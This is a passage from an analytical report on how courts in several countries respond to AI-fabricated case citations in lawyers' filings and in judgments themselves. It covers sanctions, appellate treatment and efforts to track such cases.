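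These comparisons cannot isolate the effect of candour. The Oregon firm that avoided punishment had only two invented cases to explain, whereas Couvrette's side had 23 false citations and quotations. Lawyers who lied also tended to repeat the mistake. Stronger evidence comes from the Fifth and Ninth Circuits, which each said that honesty might have reduced the penalty. A lawyer who finds an invented case in a filed brief is plainly safer admitting it, though this does not guarantee leniency.

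### Lawyers who did not write the document

Several people worked on many of these documents. The Ninth Circuit held that a signature confirms that the signer has personally reviewed the cited authorities, so a firm's ban on AI is no defence if nobody reads the cases. In the Oregon case, the local lawyer said he had not written, reviewed or signed the briefs. Clarke still made him pay because his failure to take a real part in the case had allowed the lead lawyer to file them.

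A supervising lawyer can be at fault for false citations without having signed the filing. In April 2026 a federal judge in California fined a supervisor $1,001, mainly for failing to oversee a colleague who had filed false citations, and ordered him to take four hours of training. Bloomberg Government's *Lawyer in AI Misuse Case Fined Over Subordinate Supervision* (2026) describes the ruling as rare. In a New York case, a judge fined both a newly qualified lawyer and her supervisor $1,000 and ordered their firm to pay $8,000 in fees and expenses. According to the New York State Bar Association, the supervisor said he did not know how to use AI, and the judge treated this as a further sign of incompetence.

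### England

Frederick Ayinde's lawyers cited five decisions that did not exist in his housing claim against a London council. He won temporary accommodation and most of his costs after the council missed so many deadlines that the court barred it from taking further part. His lawyers called the false citations "minor citation errors". D'Avola recounts in *The Curious Case of the Cases That Were Not* that the judge, Ritchie, disagreed and made a wasted costs order, which requires lawyers to pay personally for costs that their own misconduct caused. Ritchie did not need to decide whether AI had invented the cases, because citing them misled the court either way.

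The matter then went to the Divisional Court, a panel of senior judges who can examine whether lawyers have met their duties to the court. In its June 2025 judgment, the panel listed its possible responses. These ranged from a public admonition to contempt proceedings, which can lead to prison, and referral to the police. Between these were costs orders, striking out the case and referral to a regulator. Lawyers who deliberately file false material to interfere with justice can also be prosecuted for a criminal offence with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

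Candour was also central in this case. The barrister who had drafted the claim denied using AI to write it. The panel reasoned that she had either deliberately included false cases or used AI and lied about it in a signed statement, and that either would be contempt. But it did not start contempt proceedings against her, partly because of her inexperience and the regulator's own investigation. The judges said lawyers should not treat this decision as a precedent. The solicitors who had instructed her did not meet the threshold for contempt.

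The panel also considered a commercial claim in which a solicitor had relied on his client's legal research. Of the 45 authorities in the documents, 18 did not exist. The solicitor had not known this and so was not in contempt, but the judges referred him to his regulator.

The English judges also said that all managing partners and heads of barristers' chambers must take practical steps to make sure their lawyers understand these duties, and that the court will ask about those steps in future hearings. An American judge might excuse a firm that has a good policy, as Manasco did, but the English judges told the whole profession in advance that it needed one.

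### Canada

A study of Canadian decisions gives a better picture of ordinary outcomes than a handful of notorious cases. *Inconsistent consequences* (Macintosh Zheng, 2026) reviewed every publicly available decision between February 2024 and June 2026 in which a judge or tribunal member identified an invented citation or another misuse of AI. Of the 177 decisions, which came from 49 courts and tribunals, 151 involved nonexistent cases and 26 involved other problems, such as false quotations and invented propositions of law.

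He sorted the outcomes into three groups. A serious sanction means a costs order, a referral to a regulator, contempt proceedings, the striking out of a document or something comparable.

| Outcome | All decisions (177) | Courts (74) | Tribunals (103) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sanction | 60 (33.9%) | 16.2% | 46.6% |
| Warning | 82 (46.3%) | 45.9% | 46.6% |
| Serious sanction | 35 (19.8%) | 37.8% | 6.8% |

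Courts were more than five times as likely as administrative tribunals to impose a serious sanction. Macintosh Zheng suggests that busy tribunal members may reasonably ignore the false citations and decide the case on the remaining arguments. Proving that AI wrote something also takes time and may not affect the result. Another likely reason for the difference is that many tribunals have little or no power to award costs.

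People without lawyers, who accounted for 84.7% of the decisions, were also less likely to receive a serious sanction. They received one in 15.3% of their cases, compared with 44.4% for represented parties, although the latter figure amounts to only about 12 decisions. The study does not separate the effect of representation from that of appearing before a court or a tribunal. If people without lawyers appear more often before tribunals, that may explain part of the gap between courts and tribunals.

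Even the serious sanctions were often small. Lawyers personally paid five of the 16 costs orders. One was for C$17,550, and the other four totalled C$900. Macintosh Zheng argues for consistency rather than harsher penalties, because litigants cannot currently predict what will happen. His figures support the claim that outcomes are unpredictable, but they do not show that similar cases were treated differently, because he does not compare cases by the number of false citations or by how each person responded.

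### Australia

In an Australian case, a regulator restricted a lawyer's career without ending it. In July 2024 a solicitor from the state of Victoria gave a family court judge a list of earlier decisions, and neither she nor her staff could find them. He admitted that he had used AI in his legal software without checking the results, and apologised unconditionally. The judge accepted the apology but referred him to the state regulator because of the public interest in how lawyers use AI.

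In August 2025 the Victorian Legal Services Board changed the terms of a lawyer's licence. He may no longer run his own firm as a principal or handle clients' money. For two years he must work as an employee under supervision, with reports to the board every three months. These restrictions are much more severe than an American fine of $2,500, although they are meant to protect future clients rather than to punish.

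### People without a lawyer

Judges have reasons to treat self-represented litigants more gently than lawyers. These litigants usually have no legal training or subscription to a legal database, and a chatbot may be the only help they can afford. But Rule 11 also applies to litigants who sign their own filings, and the opponent spends the same time and money exposing an invented case, whoever cited it.

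Some American courts have penalized even litigants without lawyers. A New York appeal court held in a 2026 custody case that filing false information from an unchecked AI-drafted brief justifies a sanction, even against someone without a lawyer. A notice from Oregon Courts describes sanctions against a person who had relied on search engines and AI. In August 2026 a California appeal court ordered a married couple to pay their opponents' legal fees and left the trial court to set the amount, according to California Courts Newsroom's *C.A. Says Pro Pers Must Pay Sanctions for Fake AI-Generated Citations* (2026). When litigants have no lawyer, ordering them to repay the opponent's costs is easier to justify than a punitive fine, because it depends on the harm done rather than on the skill a court can expect.

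A litigant's legal background can make a difference, because someone trained in law can hardly claim not to know how to look up a case. In England, a former solicitor cited about 25 nonexistent cases in his appeal against the regulator's decision to end his career. He denied misusing AI and said he had found the cases through an ordinary Google search. D'Avola reports that the judge struck out his grounds of appeal and ordered him to pay costs on the indemnity basis, which is more generous to the winning side.

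### Is this an old fault with a new punishment?

Lawyers misquoted court decisions and exaggerated their holdings long before chatbots existed. Judges usually just rejected the argument, perhaps with a sharp remark. It can therefore seem unfair to remove or suspend a lawyer today for the same kind of error made by software.

The Ninth Circuit said that a lawyer breaks the rules by signing and filing a false citation, whether it came from a machine or from the lawyer's own "natural intelligence", so it was not punishing the use of AI. The judges also distinguished invented cases from ordinary slips, such as a wrong page number or a quotation attached to the wrong case, which even a careful lawyer can make. A lawyer who tries to read an invented decision will discover that it does not exist. In Alabama, Judge Manasco similarly excused small mistakes and reasonable disagreements about what a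 case means.

This is a good answer for invented cases, which were rare before chatbots, but a less complete one for misrepresented citations, which are an older problem. The Sixth Circuit removed the lawyer in *Farris* although every authority he cited was real. The judges relied on his failure to check AI-written text and on the work this caused them. A lawyer who misread the same two decisions without AI would probably have faced only criticism in the judgment, although the false quotations in *Farris* made that case worse than a simple misreading.

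When courts say the source of a false citation is irrelevant, this applies to whether a lawyer broke the rules, not to the size of the penalty. Judge Manasco chose a heavier sanction partly because AI errors had become so common, and the Ninth Circuit required two years of statements about AI. Both had reason to do so, because a chatbot can produce false authority far faster than an opponent can check it, and repeated warnings make it harder for a lawyer to claim ignorance.

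Judges disagree on how much warning lawyers need before a court can penalize them. In 2026 a Third Circuit majority only reprimanded a lawyer who had filed misleading AI summaries and then treated the matter lightly. The majority did not impose a harsher penalty because the court had not yet cautioned its lawyers about unverified AI research. The New York State Bar Association notes that a dissenting judge thought no warning was necessary. Elrod took a similar view in *Fletcher*, writing that if ignorance of the risks had ever been an excuse, it no longer was.

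## What happens in other countries when the fabricated authority is in the judgment itself?

A fabricated citation can enter a judgment in two ways. The judge or someone on the judge's staff may use AI to research or write the ruling, as in the Acre case. Or one side's lawyer may put the citation into a brief or a draft order, which the judge then adopts without checking. Most of the known cases outside Brazil come from the United States and India. Courts there have withdrawn some of the rulings, set others aside and let a few stand.

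### AI in the judge's own office

In July 2025 two US federal judges withdrew rulings after the defendants' lawyers pointed out errors. Julien Neals of New Jersey had declined to dismiss a lawsuit by investors in the drug company CorMedix. His opinion contained wrongly attributed quotations and incorrect court decisions, according to Law360's *Fed. Judges Unlikely To Face Discipline For Possible AI Use*. Henry Wingate of Mississippi had paused a state ban on diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools. Between them, the two rulings misquoted state law, named people who did not appear in the case and attributed false quotations to defendants, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. The misquotations of state law involve legal authority, unlike the false quotations attributed to defendants.

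Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the committee, asked both judges to explain. Neals (2025) replied that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. Neals already prohibited this, but had told his staff only orally. Wingate (2025) replied that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft the order from public documents in the case. Both judges said the published text was an early draft that had not gone through their usual review, which includes a citation-checking tool. Neither judge said who had released the draft or whether he had read it first.

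Neals has since put his ban in writing and tightened the review process. Wingate now has a second clerk review every draft and requires staff to print each cited case from Westlaw and attach it to the final version. The printing rule probably protects better against invented cases than a ban, which depends on every intern obeying it. Nobody can print a decision that does not exist, and the judge can see whether a printout is missing.

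Wingate replaced his order within three days. In August he called the errors "clerical", and he later told the Senate he had meant that someone failed to confirm certain information, not that the core legal reasoning was wrong. That description understates the errors if the misquoted state law was the one he had paused, which seems likely.

The judges also disagreed with Grassley about the original texts, which both had removed from the public record so that nobody would cite them in later cases. Grassley wanted them restored to preserve a transparent history. Wingate refused, but noted that the court keeps a copy and that a motion in the case includes the order as an exhibit. Neals mentioned the withdrawn draft in a footnote to his final opinion. Leaving the originals on the record with a clear notice of withdrawal would have largely addressed both concerns.

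The Indian case began with a property dispute in Vijayawada. The trial court had appointed an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property and reports on its physical features, and the defendants objected to the report. In August 2025 a judge, described by The News as a junior civil judge, dismissed their objections and cited four earlier judgments. The defendants told the Andhra Pradesh High Court that none of the four existed.

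The High Court asked the judge for an explanation. According to Verdictum's *AI-Generated Fake Citations Won’t Vitiate Judicial Order If Legal Reasoning Is Sound*, the judge admitted that AI had generated the citations, said they had been used in good faith and promised to be more careful. The High Court warned judges to verify every authority but upheld the order.

The Supreme Court of India took a much more serious view in *Gummadi Usha Rani v. Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). In an order of 27 February, two judges wrote that relying on fake judgments is "misconduct" rather than a mistake in decision-making, and that legal consequences would follow. They temporarily stopped the trial court from using the commissioner's report, appointed a senior lawyer to assist them and asked the government's top law officers and the Bar Council of India to respond. The order was interim, so the judges stated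 the principle before hearing full argument on it. They also did not discuss whether good faith matters, although the Vijayawada judge had relied on it.

### One side's draft, the judge's signature

American trial judges often announce a decision at a hearing and ask one side's lawyer to write it up. This saves time, but it means that a lawyer for one of the parties does the legal research for the order.

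In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia reviewed a trial judge's order that cited two nonexistent cases. The order refused to reopen a divorce that a husband had obtained by publishing a notice instead of having the papers delivered to his wife, Nimat Shahid. She had moved to Texas and said her husband had not tried hard enough to find her. The husband's lawyer, who had cited both cases in an earlier filing, appeared to have written the order.

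Shahid pointed out the false cases when she appealed. The husband's lawyer did not answer the point and instead filed a brief with 15 citations, 11 of which were invented or irrelevant to the argument. She cited one of the invented cases to support a request that Shahid pay the legal fees. The court fined the lawyer $2,500, the most its rules allow, and made the money payable to Shahid.

Shahid had not supplied a transcript of the hearing, and without one, Georgia's appeal courts normally presume that the trial judge followed the law. The court held that two nonexistent cases were enough to rebut the presumption. It could not meaningfully review an order with such a defect, so it vacated (cancelled) the order and told the trial court to hold a new hearing.

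Georgia's Supreme Court faced the same problem in a murder case. Hannah Payne, who was serving life in prison plus 13 years, had asked for a new trial. A prosecutor used AI to draft the order denying her request and did not check the citations. Nobody raised the problem until the Supreme Court hearing in March 2026, when the chief justice asked the prosecutor about it after both sides had finished arguing, according to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026). The prosecutor replied that she did not think the citations had been in the version she submitted. The justices then pointed out that the same cases appeared in her own briefs.

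In *Payne v. State*, Land (2026) wrote for the court that the trial judge's order contained many citations to cases that did not exist or did not support the point. The court vacated the order and suspended the prosecutor from practising before it for six months. The trial judge, whom the Atlanta Journal-Constitution names as Jewel Scott, must issue a new order, and neither side's lawyers may write it. Payne's conviction remains in place until then. The court did not decide the merits of her appeal because the false citations had "sidetracked" it.

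A month later the Court of Appeals of Georgia criticised a trial court order that the plaintiffs' lawyer had drafted in a lawsuit against a school district. The order misquoted cases, ignored binding Georgia precedent and relied on at least one invented decision. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes the court as calling it "regrettable" that the trial judge had not noticed any of the errors.

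In a California dispute over a dog named Kyra, two false citations ended up in the court's order. Leslie Munoz's former partner, Joan Pablo Torres Campos, wanted shared custody. A friend sent Munoz an article from Reddit that described "Marriage of Twigg" as a landmark ruling of the California Supreme Court. Munoz cited it in a sworn statement, and her lawyer cited it in a letter along with a second false case, "Marriage of Teegarden". The court commissioner decided against Torres and asked Torres's lawyer to write up the order. She included both cases without checking them, and the commissioner signed it.

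On appeal, Munoz's lawyer cited the cases again. Torres's side said they did not exist, but Munoz's lawyer insisted that *Twigg* was genuine and supplied a date and two more report numbers, all false. She later conceded that these details might have come from AI. She said she had not checked the case because she had seen it in the trial court's record and assumed someone had verified it. Mixon (2026), in *Citation Laundering*, uses the dispute to show how a fake case comes to look legitimate by passing through real legal documents. A judge's signature adds the most legitimacy, because lawyers have good reason to trust a citation in a court order.

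The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) reflects worse on the trial judge, who had been warned. A mother had asked for a protective order for her young son against his father. After four days of evidence, the father's closing brief cited a fictitious case, "Enrique M. v. Angelina V. (2005)", and wrongly stated that abuse requires a reasonable fear of imminent serious injury. The mother's lawyer pointed out both errors before the judge ruled.

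The judge nevertheless copied the passage into her ruling almost word for word. She changed the mother's name to "Mother" but kept the wrong citation and a missing space after a section symbol. The statutory error was serious because California law lists four kinds of abuse and any one of them is enough. The appeal court reversed the ruling in May 2026 and sent the case to a different judge. The court did not say whether AI had produced the fictitious case, and the judge's error would have been the same if a person had invented that case.

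### Civil law judges

There are fewer examples to compare from civil law countries outside Brazil. In October 2025 the press reported a disciplinary inquiry into a Lisbon Court of Appeal ruling suspected of citing nonexistent law. An inquiry is not a finding against the judges and does not by itself change the ruling, so the press coverage doesn't show how Portuguese courts would treat such a judgment.

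In other well-known civil law cases, judges used AI but did not cite fabricated authority. In 2023 a Colombian judge in Cartagena included answers from ChatGPT in a ruling on an autistic child's health cover. In judgment T-323 of 2024, the Constitutional Court left the ruling in place because the judge had used the chatbot only after reaching and justifying his decision. In the Netherlands, a district judge in Gelderland used ChatGPT in 2024 to estimate how long solar panels last. That raises a question about evidence, since the parties may want to challenge the figure.

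In October 2025 an appeal court in Esquel, in Argentine Patagonia, annulled a criminal conviction and ordered a new trial because the judgment still contained a chatbot's remark that a passage was ready to copy and paste. The court was concerned that nobody could tell how much of the reasoning was the judge's own. The Brazilian appeal panel gave a similar reason for annulling the Banco do Brasil judgment.

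In *Shahid*, the Georgia court was concerned that it could not meaningfully review the order. That concern also resembles the Brazilian rule on unreasoned judgments, although it comes from a common law system. An invented precedent therefore creates much the same difficulty for an appeal court in either tradition, whether or not a real precedent would have been binding.

### Can a ruling stand if only its authority is false?

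A judge who withdraws a ruling can avoid this question by writing a new one with real authority. Withdrawal is also much faster than an appeal. Wingate corrected his order in three days, while the mother in *Contreras* waited about 17 months for a reversal. But withdrawal is possible only if someone finds the error while the judge still has the case and the judge is willing to act. In *Contreras* the judge could have removed the false case before issuing the ruling and did not. If the judge doesn't withdraw the ruling, an appeal court has to decide how much the false authority matters.

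The Andhra Pradesh High Court let the Vijayawada order stand because the judge had stated and applied the law correctly. According to Verdictum, the High Court reasoned that a commissioner's report is only one piece of evidence, which the parties can dispute and test through cross-examination at trial. This approach is sensible when the law is settled, because an appeal court can check the answer against real authorities. Little was at stake either, since the defendants could still challenge the report at trial.

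Deleting the fabricated citations and letting the result stand works less well when a judge has to weigh competing considerations. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?* reprints the opinion in the Kyra case, which held that a judge who relies "in material part" on fictional cases abuses their discretion, even if genuine law would have allowed the same result. The invented cases stressed the parties' emotional well-being and stability, so they may have led the commissioner to give these factors more weight. An appeal court cannot assume that the commissioner would have struck the same balance without them.

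The court still ruled against Torres, holding that he had forfeited the argument because his own lawyer had drafted the order and had not objected to the false cases. It affirmed the order and fined Munoz's lawyer $5,000, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* (2026). The judges could have overlooked the forfeiture but thought doing so would excuse a breach of duty by Torres's lawyer.

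That is fair between the two sides, but it fits awkwardly with the rest of the opinion. The court condemned reliance on fake cases partly because it damages public confidence in the courts, and the public had no part in drafting the order or failing to object to it. Munoz's side had introduced the fake cases and kept the benefit of the ruling, although her lawyer was penalized. The judges called the circumstances "highly unusual", which suggests they did not expect forfeiture to save many such orders.

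The Georgia courts ruled without considering whether the result was right. In *Payne*, the Supreme Court vacated the order solely because it contained numerous false or misattributed citations. The trial judge may refuse a new trial again, this time citing real authority, but Payne, who is serving a life sentence, will then be able to see the legal grounds for the refusal and challenge them.

*Contreras* is weaker support for automatic reversal than it first appears. The California Court of Appeal said that its confidence in the outcome was sufficiently undermined, which means it considered the effect of the errors. Besides citing the fictitious case, the judge had misread the statute and ignored the mother's request for a formal statement of reasons. The misreading alone could have changed the result, since evidence of past abuse might have been enough without a fear of imminent injury.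 The court also did not certify the opinion for publication, so California lawyers generally cannot cite it as authority. The opinion in the Kyra case is published and carries more weight.

India's Supreme Court has gone furthest. On 2 July 2026 it set aside decisions by the National Company Law Tribunal and an appeal tribunal in insolvency proceedings that Jammu and Kashmir Bank had brought against the company Essel Infraprojects. The first tribunal had relied on precedents that AI had made up. *SC Zero Tolerance for AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (IANS, 2026) reports that the court held that a decision based on such precedents is "no decision in the eyes of law" and gave the first tribunal two weeks to decide again.

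This leaves little room for the High Court's approach in the Vijayawada case, though a judge might still argue that a decision is not "based on" a fake precedent if real authorities fully support it. *Citing AI-Generated Fake Precedents Is Advocate Misconduct* (Mittal, 2026) uses the word "void" in its headline for judgments based on fake precedents. That word could have large consequences, because a party normally has to appeal against a defective judgment within a time limit but can often challenge a void one much later. If nobody notices an invented precedent for five years, someone may by then have sold the disputed property or remarried after the divorce. The Indian court did not have to face that problem because it was dealing with a live appeal and ordered a prompt new decision.

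James Mixon, a managing attorney at the California Court of Appeal, argues in *The tipsy coachman needs a sober map* (2026) that fabricated authority in a judgment should always be a ground for reversal, whether or not it affected the outcome. He objects to applying the "tipsy coachman" doctrine in such cases. That doctrine lets an American appeal court uphold a correct result that a judge reached for the wrong reason, like a drunk driver who still gets the passenger home. In his view, a court cannot assess the judge's reasoning when it cannot trust the authorities behind it.

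A rule like this would be easy to apply and would give judges a strong reason to check their citations. The losing party would not have to prove what the judge would have done without the false case. But one unnecessary citation at the end of a sound judgment could force parties who did nothing wrong into a new hearing. The California test avoids this because it depends on whether the judge relied on the invented case in material part. Its weakness is that judges rarely explain how much each authority influenced them, so an appeal court should resolve real doubt in favour of the party who lost.

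### Consequences for the judge

Appeal courts have mostly penalized the lawyers in these cases and treated the judges gently. In *Payne*, the prosecutor lost her right to appear before the state's highest court for six months and had to take 12 extra hours of training. In the same opinion, the court only urged trial judges to review proposed orders carefully. The court in *Shahid* made no finding about who or what put the invented cases into the order. In the Kyra case, the commissioner had become a judge by the time the appeal court ruled, according to Daily Journal's *Commissioner, now judge, approved order with fake AI case citations* (2026).

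This is partly because an appeal court reviews rulings, while a separate body usually disciplines judges. Land expressly left any disciplinary action to the relevant authorities, including Georgia's Judicial Qualifications Commission. Judges who sign a lawyer's draft can also say that the lawyer had a duty to verify it. The California court did not accept that as a complete answer and wrote that both the court and the parties must check the citations in an order.

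Neals and Wingate, the two American judges whose own staff used AI, could not blame a lawyer, but law professors told Law360 in 2025 that neither was likely to be disciplined. Both judges accepted that the review in their offices had failed, and they changed their procedures. A lawyer who did the same would have a better chance of leniency but could still lose the case or the fee, as the Alabama and Sixth Circuit cases show. In a statement published by the Senate Judiciary Committee, Grassley argued that federal judges should meet a higher standard than lawyers because judges' rulings bind the parties.

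India is the exception so far, at least in principle. In February, its Supreme Court used the word "misconduct" about a judge's reliance on fake judgments, and in July it called such reliance a serious lapse, according to Mittal. But its practical instructions in July were for lawyers. The court asked the Bar Council of India to form a committee on advocates who cite fake precedents, and Thyagarajan reports in *Supreme Court declares zero tolerance to citing fake AI-generated judgments* that it treated citing them without verification as professional misconduct.

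*Contreras* shows the sharpest contrast with how courts treat lawyers. American courts have reserved some of their heaviest penalties for lawyers who kept relying on an invented case after someone challenged it. The judge in *Contreras* adopted an invented case after the mother's lawyer had explained that it did not exist, and the appeal court responded by reassigning the matter to another judge.

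## Who finds fabricated citations, and how many are missed?

Nobody knows how many fabricated citations reach the courts, because researchers can count only those a judge has noticed and written about. The largest count, Damien Charlotin's database, held 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*, 2026). About two-thirds of its entries are American, partly because American court records are easy to search, so the database does not show that common law courts receive more false citations than civil law courts.

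### What qualifies as an entry

Charlotin's database lists court decisions that discuss the use of AI more than in passing and find, or at least imply, that a party relied on hallucinated material. An opponent's accusation alone is not enough, though he makes some exceptions, which he describes as a judgment call. He does not try to track every false citation in court filings.

The database therefore covers more than fabricated citations. Its oldest entry is a ruling by Brazil's Superior Electoral Court on 14 April 2023, two months before *Mata*. A lawyer had asked to join a case as an *amicus curiae*, an outsider who offers the court a view, and had attached a fable co-written with ChatGPT. According to Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, the court held that electoral cases do not allow such interventions and fined the lawyer R$2,604 for bad-faith litigation. The entry mentions no invented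 precedent. Misrepresented citations are also common. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) counts 933 cases, out of 2,203 in October 2026, in which someone cited a real authority for something it does not support.

The definition can also exclude decisions about fabricated citations if the judge does not discuss where they came from. The Orléans tribunal warned a lawyer about references found "by any means whatsoever", and Spain's Constitutional Court said it did not matter whether AI had produced the false quotations. Whether such rulings qualify depends on how Charlotin reads them. He included *H. C. v. Contreras* and marked the AI use as "Implied", although the appeal court had not said who or what invented the case.

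### Growth, and a possible decline

Charlotin began collecting cases in April 2025, so he had to find the 2023 and 2024 decisions afterwards and probably missed more of them than of later ones. Willison (2025), a software developer, noted 116 cases from 12 countries in late May 2025. By the end of December there were 712, about 90% of them from 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Langham's *Confronting the Hard Numbers Behind Lawyers, AI, and Phantom Precedents* (2026) gives 11 US cases in 2023, 37 in 2024, 524 in 2025 and 668 in 2026 up to 27 July.

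The worldwide figures then seem to fall. Robert reports 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second, 376 for the third and 117 for the unfinished fourth. Charlotin attributes most of this decline to better AI models and tools.

Some of the decline may disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions to the database. In October 2026, Demir counted 2,203 cases, with 1,264 from 2026 and 939 from earlier years. The database held only 712 cases at the end of 2025, so Charlotin later found more than 200 older decisions, which increased the total for those years by about 32%. If the count for the third quarter of 2026 grows by half that percentage, it will match the second quarter's.

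Some evidence counts against the explanation that models have improved. Demir cites research in which GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, invented citations more often than the best version of GPT-4o from mid-2024. But that comparison is weak evidence about the models lawyers were using by autumn 2026. Another possible explanation is that filings now contain fewer invented cases and more misrepresented ones, which judges are less likely to notice because the cited decisions exist.

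### Where the entries come from

According to Vaquill, an American legal data company, the database listed 2,184 cases on 12 October 2026, of which 1,492 (68%) came from the United States. The other 692 came from dozens of countries. Brazil, Italy, Spain and the Netherlands were already among the 12 countries listed in May 2025.

Few of the newest entries in Charlotin's database come from civil law countries. Three lists of the 50 most recent decisions, taken between January and May 2026, included 133 American decisions out of 150 and only three from civil law countries. Those three were a fine from Concepción, Chile, in the January list and two April decisions, one from an Amsterdam court and one from a Belgian immigration tribunal. The Belgian case involved a fabricated exhibit or submission, so only two of the 150 are civil law decisions about invented case law.

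American decisions make up 89% of these recent entries, well above their share of the whole database, which suggests that decisions from other countries take longer to reach Charlotin. He relies on referrals as well as his own searches, and many entries credit the person or organisation that supplied them. The entries for all eight Canadian decisions in the three lists credit Courtready. A country where nobody regularly sends in decisions will appear to have fewer cases than its courts have dealt with.

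### Lawyers and people without lawyers

Vaquill counted 885 American entries involving self-represented litigants (59%) and 587 involving lawyers. The self-represented share has hardly changed. In Langham's figures, it was 59% in 2025 and 61% in the first seven months of 2026. It was higher in Macintosh Zheng's Canadian study.

People without lawyers bring far fewer than 59% of American lawsuits. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined about 2.8 million federal civil cases, excluding prisoners' petitions, and found that self-represented plaintiffs brought 11.33% of them before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 and 16.94% afterwards. The comparison with the 59% figure is rough because Charlotin also counts defendants and state courts, but the gap is large. Liu and colleagues note that unrepresented litigants often do not know that AI can invent cases.

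Cohen-Sasson also looked for signs of AI in the wording of 12,842 complaints by people without lawyers. After allowing for false alarms, the test flagged 13.9% of recent complaints that did not use a standard court form. These complaints contained many more citations than the others, and courts dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%) and at earlier stages. If a judge dismisses a complaint because it states no valid claim, nobody may have needed to look up its citations, so some fabrications probably go unnoticed.

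### Pfefferkorn's study of 114 cases

*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) examines which lawyers were filing false material. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, downloaded the American entries in Charlotin's database on 9 October 2025 and selected those involving lawyers, federal defenders or paralegals. She removed one duplicate and two cases in which the litigant had no lawyer, which left 114 cases. She identified each lawyer, firm and client from the court orders and, where necessary, the dockets. She took most firm sizes from the firms' websites, but sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone.

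Some cases involved more than one firm, so her figures for size cover 129 firms and public offices.

| Size | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| One lawyer | 65 | 50.4% |
| 2 to 25 lawyers | 51 | 39.5% |
| 26 to 100 lawyers | 4 | 3.1% |
| More than 100 lawyers | 7 | 5.4% |
| Government | 2 | 1.6% |

In 64 of the 114 cases (56%), the false material came from the plaintiff's side, and in 35 (31%) it came from the defence. The rest, such as bankruptcies, fit neither category. The AI tool was identified in only 34 cases. Of those, 18 involved ChatGPT and six involved tools from Westlaw, the next most common source.

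The result on firm size is hard to interpret. Pfefferkorn describes the American legal profession as dominated by small and solo practices, but she does not compare her 90% with the share of litigation they handle. Lawyers in small firms may make more of these errors because they have less help and fewer subscriptions. Their errors may also be easier to catch, because a solo lawyer who sues a large company will often face a defence firm with the staff and databases to check every citation. This could also help explain why plaintiffs' lawyers appear more often.

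The figures for tools have a similar limit. A year later, Vaquill found that only 117 of the 587 American entries involving lawyers named a tool, and about half of those 117 again mentioned ChatGPT or another GPT model. Without knowing how many lawyers use each product, we can't tell whether ChatGPT is riskier or just more popular.

Pfefferkorn left out 160 cases involving self-represented litigants, so her study describes a minority of the people whom courts had caught.

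### Why opponents check

The database does not record who discovered each error, and Pfefferkorn's sample combines errors found by opponents with those found by courts, so evidence of who finds them has to come from individual cases.

In common law courts, the opposing party often finds the fabricated citations. The airline's lawyers in *Mata*, the prisoner's lawyers in Alabama and the brothers' lawyers in the Oregon winery dispute all found invented cases in the other side's documents. In an Australian case summarised by Charlotin, a government minister told the court that several authorities in an applicant's submissions did not exist.

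Opponents have good reason to look for fabricated citations. Exposing an invented case removes support for the other side's argument, damages its lawyer's credibility and may lead to an award of costs. Even a party that loses can benefit. In January 2026 a district court in Nazareth, Israel, refused to award legal costs to the winning side because that side had relied on a fabricated case, according to Charlotin's January list.

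Large firms also find fabricated citations in each other's filings. On 9 April 2026 the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed a bankruptcy motion containing invented and misquoted cases. Charlotin records that the opposing firm, Boies Schiller Flexner, raised the problem, and that Sullivan & Cromwell apologised and filed corrected papers.

However, an opponent who finds a false citation does not always create a public record of it. The judge may never write about the citation if the lawyer who filed the document withdraws it within the 21 days that Rule 11 allows, or if the parties settle. Other opponents may not check the citations. An opponent with a strong case may decide that checking is not worth the fee, and one without a lawyer may not know how to check.

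### Why judges check, or do not

Judges found the false citations in most of the civil law cases where the discoverer is known. They were Zanin and Schietti in Brazil, Spitaleri in Syracuse, the administrative judges in Milan and Spain's Constitutional Court. The exceptions are Florence, where an artist found them, and Acre, where a lawyer did. This pattern would be expected if civil law judges research the law independently, but these are only a few publicised cases. In three of them, the judges also had an advantage because the false citation was to their own court's case law.

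American judges also find errors without the opponent's help. In January 2026, a Texas appeal court could find almost none of the case law cited in a self-represented litigant's brief. In May, a federal judge in Delaware found a nonexistent authority, told the plaintiff, and disregarded every argument that depended on it.

A judge who notices a doubtful citation can also ignore it. Under *iura novit curia*, a German or French judge can apply the relevant article of the code without mentioning a precedent that would not have been binding anyway. This takes less time than proving that the precedent is invented, but the judgment then contains no record of the problem. Article 489 of Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure prevents judges from ignoring a cited precedent, so Brazilian judges probably produce more written findings that a precedent does not exist.

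Common law judges also sometimes leave open whether a filing contains fabricated material. In *Mendez v. City of Topeka*, a federal judge in Kansas warned a self-represented plaintiff without establishing whether the brief contained any. Charlotin then ran the brief through PelAIkan, an automated checker he developed, which identified at least two fabrications. He has an interest in showing that his product works, but the case illustrates how fabrications can go unidentified even when a judge is suspicious.

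### Later chances to find an error

If the opponent and the trial judge both miss a false citation, someone else may catch it on appeal. The Georgia Supreme Court noticed the invented cases in Hannah Payne's murder case only at that stage. But most judgments are never appealed, and lawyers preparing an appeal focus on points that could change the result.

Legal publishers see the citation even later, and only if it appears in a judgment or another document they collect. They link each judgment to the authorities it cites, so a citation with nothing to link to should stand out.

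Journalists have also found fabricated citations. In March 2026, *La Presse* reported that a Quebec Superior Court judge's own reasons for judgment appeared to cite fictitious cases, according to National Magazine's *The Missing Defendant in Canada's Fictitious Case Law Crisis*. Nobody has definitively established whether AI was responsible.

### How access to judgments affects detection

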